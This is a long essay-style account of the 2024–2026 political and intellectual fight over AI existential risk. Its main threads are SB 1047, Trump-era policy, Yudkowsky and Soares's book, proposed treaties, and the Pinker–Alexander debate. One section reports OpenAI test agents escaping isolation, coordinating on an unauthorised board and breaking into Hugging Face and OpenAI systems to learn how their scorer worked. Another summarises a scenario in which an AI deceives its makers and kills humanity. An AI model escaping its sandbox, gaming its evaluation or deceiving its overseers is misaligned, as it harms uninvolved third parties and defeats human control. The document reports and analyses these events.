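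Other opponents attacked the sponsors. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* blamed a movement funded by billionaires and driven by a prediction of human extinction. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", with nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder. He described a "doomer echo chamber" whose members wanted to be in charge of AI themselves. He also reported that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had co-founded a company that might have sold help with complying, and that once the press noticed, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake. This gave a specific example of what Andreessen had suspected when he wrote of Baptists and bootleggers. The bill's opponents had interests too,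 and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among them, while Anthropic and Musk, who also built large models, gave cautious support.

Wiener answered the investors first, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He denied that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. The bill then required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which means knowingly lying. He pointed out that start-ups do not spend $100 million training a model, that people harmed by a model could already sue its maker, and that a company could not escape the law by moving to Texas unless it stopped doing business in California. He overstated his case once, when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. TechCrunch reported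 in August that new amendments had just removed a power to sue beforehand. The same amendments dropped the perjury penalty.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), sent to a congresswoman in August, Wiener complained that opponents dismissed his supporters as doomers obsessed with "Terminator". He said that whatever the truth about such risks, they were "not the focus of this legislation". He was worried about new germs and attacks on the power grid. The bill's text matched that description, though some of his best-known supporters, including Hinton and Bengio, did fear extinction. Bengio (2024) called the bill a "bare minimum". A legislator who fears a blackout and a scientist who fears extinction can support the same audit.

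Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and expense and ignored whether anyone was using a system for something risky. He said this focus on large models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. If he was right about small models, that is a reason for a wider law. He did not endorse the opponents' view of doomers. He said he disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve, and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later he signed another bill of Wiener's, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require audits or a means of shutting models down.

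### Washington takes up the argument

In May 2024, Cowen wrote in Bloomberg that AI safety was "dead", because a Senate plan for AI put so much weight on investment. Nine months later, Vice President JD Vance opened his speech to world leaders at the Paris AI summit by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He added that not every safety concern would be dropped, and that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit.

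Thierer had by then moved to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. On the day of the speech, R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of the precautionary principle in favour of permissionless innovation. Thierer had used that phrase in a think tank's book eleven years earlier, and it was now being used to describe American policy.

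Vance had complained about timidity, but the administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, was more cautious than his speech. Published in July 2025 and written with Ball's help, it aimed to speed up permits for data centres and to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also called for research into how models work inside and how to control them, and for tests of whether the most capable ones could help people make biological weapons. That same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, so in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

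David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, used the word "doomer" more than any other adviser. In August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", because no superintelligence had spun out of control and competition among AI companies was healthy. This was a fair criticism of anyone who had expected an explosion of progress by that summer, but hardly any of the well-known risk advocates had. *AI 2027*, among the most alarming forecasts, predicted the explosion for two years later, and a warning about what happens if someone builds superintelligence can't be proved wrong until someone builds it.

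In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", comparing people to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. Clark replied to Sacks, in a post quoted by Gizmodo, that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and the importance of a single federal standard. Semafor's technology editor called Sacks's theory "a convenient line for the accelerationists" in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025).

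A month later Sacks said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with $1 billion of donors' money. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and the few rich people who fund many of them. One of these funders is Buterin, who favours technological progress. Open Philanthropy replied that it believes technology has drastically improved human life, and that much of its work promotes scientific progress. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about.

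The donors and their money are real, but Sacks's evidence that they changed public opinion was a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents and only 39% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. Stanford University's AI Index, which published those figures, also gave 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. A plot to brainwash Americans would not explain the Dutch figure. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022. In Davos in January 2026, Sacks called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury" and warned that 1,200 state AI laws could cause America to lose the AI race with China (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

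### Peter Thiel on the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made a stranger and more interesting version of the charge. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. The Guardian and The Washington Post obtained recordings. Thiel said that in earlier centuries people would have imagined this figure as a mad scientist, but that today it would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He had outlined the reasoning in an interview with The New York Times that June:

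1. Some technologies could destroy civilisation.
2. The only sure way to stop everyone from building them is a power that reaches everywhere.
3. People who hear about Armageddon all day will accept such a power if it promises them "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters.
4. A world government has no rivals and no outside, so if it becomes a tyranny nobody can escape it or overthrow it.

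Unlike Sacks, Thiel did not call the danger imaginary. He said he feared both Armageddon and the world state, and thought people were too relaxed about the second. He feared that risk advocates would succeed, and did not accuse them of making people give up.

He could have found support in their own literature. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom concluded that if some future invention let almost anyone destroy a city, civilisation might need very intrusive surveillance and effective global government, though he did not recommend setting them up straight away. In a chapter on totalitarianism for a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

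The second step is the weak one. Governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, through treaties with varying amounts of verification and without merging into one state. Thiel would have to show that AI is harder to control than either, in a way that only a world government could handle. Ross Douthat, who interviewed him for the Times, challenged him over his own career by asking whether an Antichrist who wanted to watch everyone would find Palantir's software useful. Thiel was also an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

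### Leading the Future

Most of the political money went into a more ordinary effort, a network called Leading the Future. Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and several other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It is built around a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. The network backs politicians of both parties who want a single, light set of national AI rules, and opposes those who support what it considers a patchwork of state laws that would slow America down and help China.

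Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Some of its advertisements attacked his old job at Palantir, whose software the immigration authorities use, rather than his opinions about AI. This may suggest that the doomer charge is less effective with voters. A rival network, Public First, favours stronger rules and is led by two former congressmen, one from each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's political arm in February 2026, which let critics dismiss either side's message as bought.

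### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they urge readers to make sure that no one builds one. In the last chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", they take encouragement from the fact that governments have so far avoided the nuclear war many people expected in the 1950s.

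They argue that because engineers train a model instead of writing its behaviour, it ends up with wants only loosely related to what training rewarded. Evolution similarly trained people to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners with no calories. What a superintelligence wanted most would probably be just as odd, and would not include living humans. It would also win any conflict, in ways its victims could no more predict than the Aztecs could have predicted guns. Engineers would therefore have to succeed on the first attempt, a point Christiano had conceded in 2022.

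They demand a worldwide halt. Governments would gather the most advanced AI chips into places that inspectors can monitor, and outlaw research that makes powerful AI cheaper. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without supervision. Other countries would have to be ready to destroy an unsupervised data centre if the country that built it ignored every warning.

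Optimists disliked the book's method as much as its conclusion. In their review, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", Barnett and his two co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate as much work as it can, complained that the book leans on parables and the comparison with evolution, and makes no prediction that anyone could check in time. They also said its authors do not count decent behavior by today's models as evidence. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence and once directed research at Yudkowsky's institute, argued that minds develop their values together with their understanding, so a very intelligent system that grows up among people is unlikely to end up with a pointless obsession. He thought secretive development by a few companies was the greater danger.

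The complaint about predictions is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can often foresee an ending without knowing the steps, just as an amateur playing a chess program knows he will lose but not how. That is reasonable for chess, where thousands of amateurs have already lost. For superintelligence, the confidence has to come from the argument, which relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who takes the risk seriously, pointed out that developers can examine a model, test it and try again, whereas nothing in evolution checked creatures' intentions or revised the plan. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk, noted that its argument depends on a sudden jump from harmless systems to unstoppable ones, and that the book does surprisingly little to show this jump will happen. If progress is gradual, developers may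 get several attempts at the problem. These objections don't make the book fatalistic, but its prediction that "everyone dies" does look too certain.

In his spring 2026 essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", Dean Ball calls techno-optimism a duty owed to ancestors and descendants. He accuses many people in AI safety of assuming that a superintelligence could do anything simply because it is a superintelligence. He does not believe that the mere existence of a single model will change the world too fast for anyone to influence the outcome. He is right that "it would be clever enough" is a bad answer to a practical question. But the warning doesn't require omnipotence, only a system, or a great many copies of one, that can outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

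### Who gets the powers, and who gives them back

Libertarians answer that even if the book is right about the danger, a government able to enforce its remedy would be dangerous too. Roger Bate draws on the pandemic to make this case in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, which he wrote in January 2026 for the Brownstone Institute, a group formed to oppose Covid restrictions. He says that when officials believe the stakes are existential, they reward certainty, punish dissent, and then keep the powers they took. He argues that liability and competition restrain a private company at least a little, but a government acting to prevent a hypothetical disaster can call every failure a necessity and keep the details secret.

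The economic historian Robert Higgs found a pattern like this in twentieth-century America, where government grew in each crisis and afterwards shrank, but not to its old size. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force, because every president since has renewed it. But states lifted their Covid lockdowns, and in 2020 Congress let lapse the part of the Patriot Act that the government had used to justify collecting Americans' phone records. Powers are hardest to take back when the threat never visibly ends, and a ban on superintelligence would create powers of that kind.

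Risk advocates can hardly dismiss the danger of a permanent world tyranny, since it is an existential catastrophe by their own definition, but they can weigh it against the risk from AI. If a strict treaty would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 4% and add a 2% risk of lasting tyranny, it is worth having. If the risk from AI was only 1% to begin with, no treaty that adds a 2% risk of tyranny is worth having. People who agree about the value of liberty will therefore still disagree about treaties as long as they disagree about how large the risk from AI is without one.

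The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, whose draft agreement of November 2025 shows how much control would be needed. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, and bring any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips under monitoring. The second number follows from the first. One such chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need

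10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years to reach the limit. Gamers and most small businesses could carry on as before. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, about three times less each year by Epoch AI's estimate. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. So the agreement also restricts research on more efficient methods, which means that officials would decide which ideas computer scientists may pursue. Counting chips in warehouses is a modest power. Policing research is the kind of power Bate has in mind, and MIRI's draft needs both.

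In early 2026, libertarians got a better example than Covid. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened to cut it off from major business partners. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that a federal judge called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Ball, who had helped write the same administration's AI plan, opposed the Pentagon's decision. The episode is good evidence that a government will try to force an AI company to do what it wants. But the government used its powers over defence contracts, and did so while boasting of how few AI rules it had, so declining to pass safety laws does not keep the state away from AI.

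Reason would prefer developers to build respect for liberty into the models themselves, and it quotes Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance, telling engineers to "design against the worst possible case". Yudkowsky would agree with Snowden's advice, but he would add that nobody knows how to put a value into a model "at the deepest level", as the magazine recommends, which is why he wants a halt.

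The same article describes a cartoon about a Western Union lineman electrocuted above a New York street in 1889, and expresses relief that nobody responded with a moratorium on electricity. New York came closer to one than the article suggests. The mayor had unsafe overhead wires cut down, and parts of the city went dark for weeks. The companies buried their cables, and the use of electricity recovered.

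### The race with China

The argument that has influenced politicians most is that China won't slow down if America does. Reason says a moratorium would give rivals "a dangerous advantage", and Andreessen's firm made the same argument against SB 1047, a bill about audits. In May 2025 Douthat asked Vance whether he could imagine America pausing. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether a pause might leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

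The argument is weak against a law that adds some paperwork to a $100 million project, unless someone shows that the paperwork takes long enough to matter. It is strong against a halt by one country alone, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept it in that case, which is why they ask for a treaty. But they reject its assumption that winning a race to superintelligence is worth something, which is true only if the winner can control the superintelligence. If they are right that nobody can yet, the people of the winning country die with everyone else, and Chinese leaders have the same reason to stop as American ones.

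That leaves the question of cheating. Let G be what a government thinks it would gain by secretly building superintelligence, L what it would lose if others caught it, and q the chance that they would. It keeps its word if:

q × L > (1 − q) × G

If the gain looks four times as large as the loss, inspectors have to catch more than 80% of cheats. If leaders believe that the machine would kill them, the gain is negative and they would hardly need inspecting. Persuading leaders of the danger therefore reduces the need for verification, which is one answer to the complaint that risk advocates talk too much about doom.

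Thierer has argued since a 2023 paper for R Street that such agreements fail in practice, because states cheat and because enforcing one by airstrike could start the war it was meant to avoid. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports his case. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Supporters of an agreement can cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a total of 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each side watched the other. AI chips are easier to hide than missiles, though large clusters of them are conspicuous. By June 2026 nobody had tested whether China would sign an agreement. Its premier had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in 2025, but this was not an offer to stop development.

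### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and soon afterwards there was gunfire at or near the house. Critics of AI doom talk said that those who spread it shared the blame. Many quoted Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article, which said that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

Much of what circulated about the suspect came from people with a side in the argument. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, said that week that the man accused of throwing the bomb had joined the group's online chat server and posted about 30 messages. Shapira recalled, though he was unsure of the exact words, that in some of them the man said there was not much anyone could do and that he might take matters into his own hands. Shapira said other members had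 told the man that this was not what they did. He called both attacks "extremely unacceptable". Shapira was candid about a connection that was embarrassing for the group, but his account is a campaigner's memory and does not establish a motive.

His guest, the short seller Steven Balik, said that a man who mentions airstrikes is "calling for bombing stuff". Shapira replied that Yudkowsky had proposed a treaty, and that treaties on deadly matters ultimately rest on force. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in a note he added to his article the day after it appeared, writing that politics rests on force and that a writer ought to admit it. Asking governments to enforce a law after giving notice is plainly different from asking a reader to burn down a house. Neither the article nor the proposed treaty comes close to incitement under American law. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has protected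 even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

The critics' better point is that if a million people come to believe a few named executives are about to kill their children, one or two may be violent, whatever the authors intended. A sneering column in The Blaze (2026) made the link, comparing a strike on data centres to "a Molotov through Sam Altman’s window" and calling the doomers' outlook "deeply despairing". Despair is the worrying part, because someone who thinks that laws and treaties might work has a reason to write to a senator. The messages Shapira remembered, if he remembered them correctly, came from someone who no longer thought so. Yudkowsky's 2022 post warned against breaking ethical rules in desperation, but a reader might remember only its low estimate of humanity's chances.

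The argument about dangerous rhetoric also applies to techno-optimists. Andreessen wrote that deaths which faster AI would have prevented are a form of murder. A reader who took him literally would conclude that legislators who try to regulate AI, such as Scott Wiener, are planning mass murder.

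## The agent break-ins and the Pinker–Alexander exchange, July to December 2026

Before the summer of 2026, arguments about AI doom were mostly about machines that nobody had built. Then OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, while testing how well they could hack. The company thought it had isolated them, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online hub for AI models and tools. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they did it mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary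 Cacophony* that the agents also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him, putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Philip Ball recounts that Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, and that the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

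Employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

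### What optimists made of the break-ins

On 8 September the political commentator Richard Hanania compared the alarm to a badly designed crash test. In Hanania (2026), *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, engineers remove a car's seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes, crash it, and conclude from the damage to the dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks most of the worrying AI incidents are like this, because they happen when testers have taken the safeguards away, though he agrees that there are reasons for concern. He also argues that important technologies outside medicine nearly always bring risks, and that these usually show up fast, as they did with cars, trains and aircraft, which killed people as soon as they came into use.

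The crash-test comparison suits a test whose effects stay in the laboratory, but the July test affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Hanania's argument also works only if the missing safeguards would have prevented the break-in. A company can add filters that make a product refuse dangerous requests from customers, but those filters do little about agents that the company runs for its own tests and research. The company would also run a much more capable system internally before releasing it to customers.

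His point about speed is better. If AI's faults show up early and on a small scale, engineers can learn from them, much as Wildavsky hoped. The July break-ins offered such a lesson with fairly little harm. Nobody died, and by the end of September OpenAI had decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Risk advocates would answer that an AI model, unlike a car in a crash test, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

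Zack Korman drew a different lesson from another break-in, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) argues that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". This is a more specific version of the complaint that doom talk crowds out real problems, and people could check it, for instance by comparing security at companies that talk a lot about superintelligence with security at companies that don't. But preventing mundane harms and containing a superintelligence require much of the same work, because both involve building agents that can't get out of their test environments.

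Some optimists thought no incident could change their minds. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who once had "e/acc" in his online profile, debated Liron Shapira that autumn. In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan said he expected AI to start improving itself within a year, and gave a 5% chance that by 2050 people would have discarded every human body for a silicon one. He put the chance of doom by then at "literally zero". Shapira asked whether he could imagine an incident far more shocking than the one at Hugging Face. Narayanan said he expected "way, way crazier things" but still ruled out the death of all humans.

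Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because the rule multiplies the prior odds by a factor that reflects the strength of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Narayanan argues that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which someone has to pay for every data centre, so the market will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. This argument is less reassuring because about 700 of the agents in July cooperated instead of competing, though they were copies working on similar tasks and not products of rival firms. He also said that all economists agree with him, but Shapira had already debated an economist, Noah Smith, who put the risk at 0.1% rather than zero.

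Tyler Cowen's challenge was financial. If people really expect doom, he asked, why don't they bet on falling share prices? They could buy put options, which pay out when a share falls below a set price. An option is a poor bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect, but a slower catastrophe might crash the market first. Shapira answered with a calculation of what shares are worth to someone who expects doom, and got about 20 times next year's profits, roughly what investors were paying. A simple version shows how that can happen. Let r be the yearly return that investors demand, g the growth of profits, and h the yearly chance of a catastrophe that wipes everything out. A share is then worth this many times its yearly profit:

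1 / (r + h − g)

If r is 8%, an investor who expects 3% growth and no catastrophe would pay 20 times profits. So would an investor who thinks AI will raise growth to 8% and puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 5%. High share prices are therefore consistent with both views. Interest rates are harder for risk advocates to explain, and Shapira listed them in the episode as the point "where Cowen has me". People who expect to be either dead or very rich before long have little reason to save, so they should lend only at high rates. Interest rates are fair evidence of what investors believe, but investors can be wrong. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, when the coronavirus was already spreading.

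### Who changed position

President Trump did not want to slow AI down and promised never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he brought company heads to the White House to sign an accord to police themselves. The next day, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira thought Trump was warming to AI safety and paying it some lip service. Wright, a science writer, thought the president was "trying to avoid getting run over by the doom train". He guessed that the investigation would outlast the November elections, help Republican candidates in the meantime, and lead to nothing.

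Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, the network that opposes state AI laws. In January, Amodei had opposed drastic action for the time being, but by September he wanted the whole industry to coordinate its pace, though he made an exception for competition with China and wanted to keep controls on chips. China rejected the idea. Because it was responding to an American executive's essay rather than a draft treaty, its refusal doesn't settle how it would respond to a treaty, but it does support people who doubt that a joint slowdown is possible.

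In November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that he urged the industry to leave its "default path" and question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, responded by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

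Wang's remark about inevitability is relevant because critics of the industry had started to accuse it of fatalism too. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, written in the week of Coxon's resignation, says that alarmists inside the companies want people to accept AI as inevitable and ask how to build it rather than whether to. It complains that such people don't believe in a future where humans "can decide, collectively" against a technology that might kill them. Ball likewise blames a "capitalistic story" that treats technical progress as something like a law of nature. This charge is closer to the strict meaning of fatalism than most of what techno-optimists had said about doomers, and it fits anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone but keeps building it because others will. It applies less well to the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" a little later, who wanted a slower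 pace but not necessarily a halt.

### Alexander's challenge

On 20 September Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had been mocking fears of AI doom on social media, and Alexander wrote that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Alexander proposed that the audience vote on the winner, with stakes of $5,000 against $1,000.

Pinker declined in Quillette six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he compares himself to a duellist who fires into the ground. He calls formal debates a spectator sport that rewards quick put-downs and depends on who happens to be in the audience. He and Matt Ridley won one against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, but he says it was not edifying. He also thinks people should bet on predictions anyone can verify, rather than on an audience's mood.

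Pinker apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but he still called most doom scenarios "preposterous". He began with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips because its makers asked for paperclips. Alexander had accused him of saying, or helping others say, that people fear AI because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker replied that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

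Alexander answered on 6 October with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and joked that he had proposed one because California law forbids challenging anyone to a duel. He still thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable", but promised to address the arguments first. Pinker replied on 23 November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Its title comes from Tom Lehrer's cheerful 1959 song about nuclear war.

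### "AI 2027"

Pinker's essay opens with a passage from "AI 2027" in which nearly everyone on Earth dies. Alexander wrote the scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published it in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to do AI research, so each system helps build a better one. By autumn 2027, the latest system is better at this research than any human, and staff find signs that it has been deceiving them. With a Chinese rival only months behind, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

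From that point the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee goes on. Its AI designs a successor that is loyal to the AI and not to the company. The successor later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart to create a joint system, Consensus-1. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and the Dow Jones share index passes one million, which Pinker notes is 20 times its present level. Robots build factories across the prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 the AI decides people are too much of an impediment and kills them with engineered diseases, then sends drones after the survivors.

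In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the suspect system and brings in outside researchers, who build replacements with reasoning that people can read. Humanity survives, though a few people hold frightening amounts of power. "AI 2027" may have faults, but it isn't fatalistic, because the outcome depends on one vote.

Pinker is a little unfair about the dates. He writes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' "modal (most likely) year". In the passage he quotes, however, people die in 2030. The authors meant that 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to overtake its makers. Their medians were later, so they thought this would more likely than not happen after 2027.

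Even so, that title invited criticism. A detailed story feels more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable, and Pinker has spent years teaching readers to notice this. The scenario is useful, though, because it commits its authors to a sequence of steps, so a critic can say which one he doubts.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker doubts an early step in the argument for doom. He says doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull people, then clever people, then a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that handles some kinds of problem well and others badly. However clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

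Pinker and Alexander had debated AI before, in a June 2022 email discussion about whether language models like GPT-3 would keep improving as companies made them larger. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by what GPT-3 could do, while Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by its blunders. A follow-up came in July. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) sympathises with Pinker and connects his attitude with his research on regular and irregular verbs, which involved working out the details of a mechanism. A person trained that way wants to know how a superintelligence would do something, and wouldn't accept "by being very intelligent" as an answer.

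Alexander's reply in October is deliberately simple. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that machines will at some point surpass people. He accepts that improvement will eventually level off, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below the human level.

Alexander then goes through Pinker's record. In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-3 could not reliably answer how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right, and Pinker guessed that they would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 answered correctly with ease. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models at the time could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. He wrote then that he doubted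 AI would "improve exponentially", which is a weaker claim than Alexander makes it sound, since a technology can improve a great deal without doing so exponentially. But Alexander, not Pinker, was right about the direction of progress. Alexander's last example is a model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 that OpenAI says has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow.

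Pinker had already admitted in his September letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist") (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report that relays an account in The Decoder.

Part of Alexander's answer concerns what psychologists call g, the general factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and IQ tests depend on this. Alexander reminds Pinker that Pinker himself has defended the idea. In an earlier email exchange, the commentator Hanania had suggested to Pinker that defending g against silly objections might have led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence running through all species and machines. Alexander thinks there more or less is one. He cites studies that found something like g within rats, primates and birds, and also across species, and suggests that it may be a fairly simple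 function of how many neurons an animal has.

For AI he cites Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a range of tests. A little algebra shows how strong that is. If n tests all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the largest single factor explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

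For a single factor to explain 80% of the variation in scores across eight tests, the tests must correlate at about 0.77. Human mental tests tend to correlate at around 0.4, which would give just under half. So AI models differ along one main line even more than people do. The 80% applies to all eight tests together, though, and the factor may explain much less of the variation on any particular test.

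The comparison is also complicated because the models in such a study vary enormously in size and training, from small old ones to large recent ones. A psychologist who gave the same tests to toddlers and adults together would find a huge general factor as well, and much of it would be age. This weakens the claim that AI has a single underlying ability, as g is supposed to be. But Alexander needs only the practical claim that nearly everything improves at once when companies make models bigger and train them on more data, which this problem hardly affects.

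The theory about neurons is weaker. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mostly coordinates movement. Where the neurons are and what they do must matter too, as someone who thinks about mechanisms would expect. Alexander calls the theory speculative and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

Alexander says the word "intelligent" is like "big", which is vague in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones, such as comparing a cruise ship with a person. To make fun of Pinker's position, he borrows a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. They argued that it is naive to speak of "bigger" machines because size isn't one quantity. Some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, a snake is long but has hardly any height, and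 a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it.

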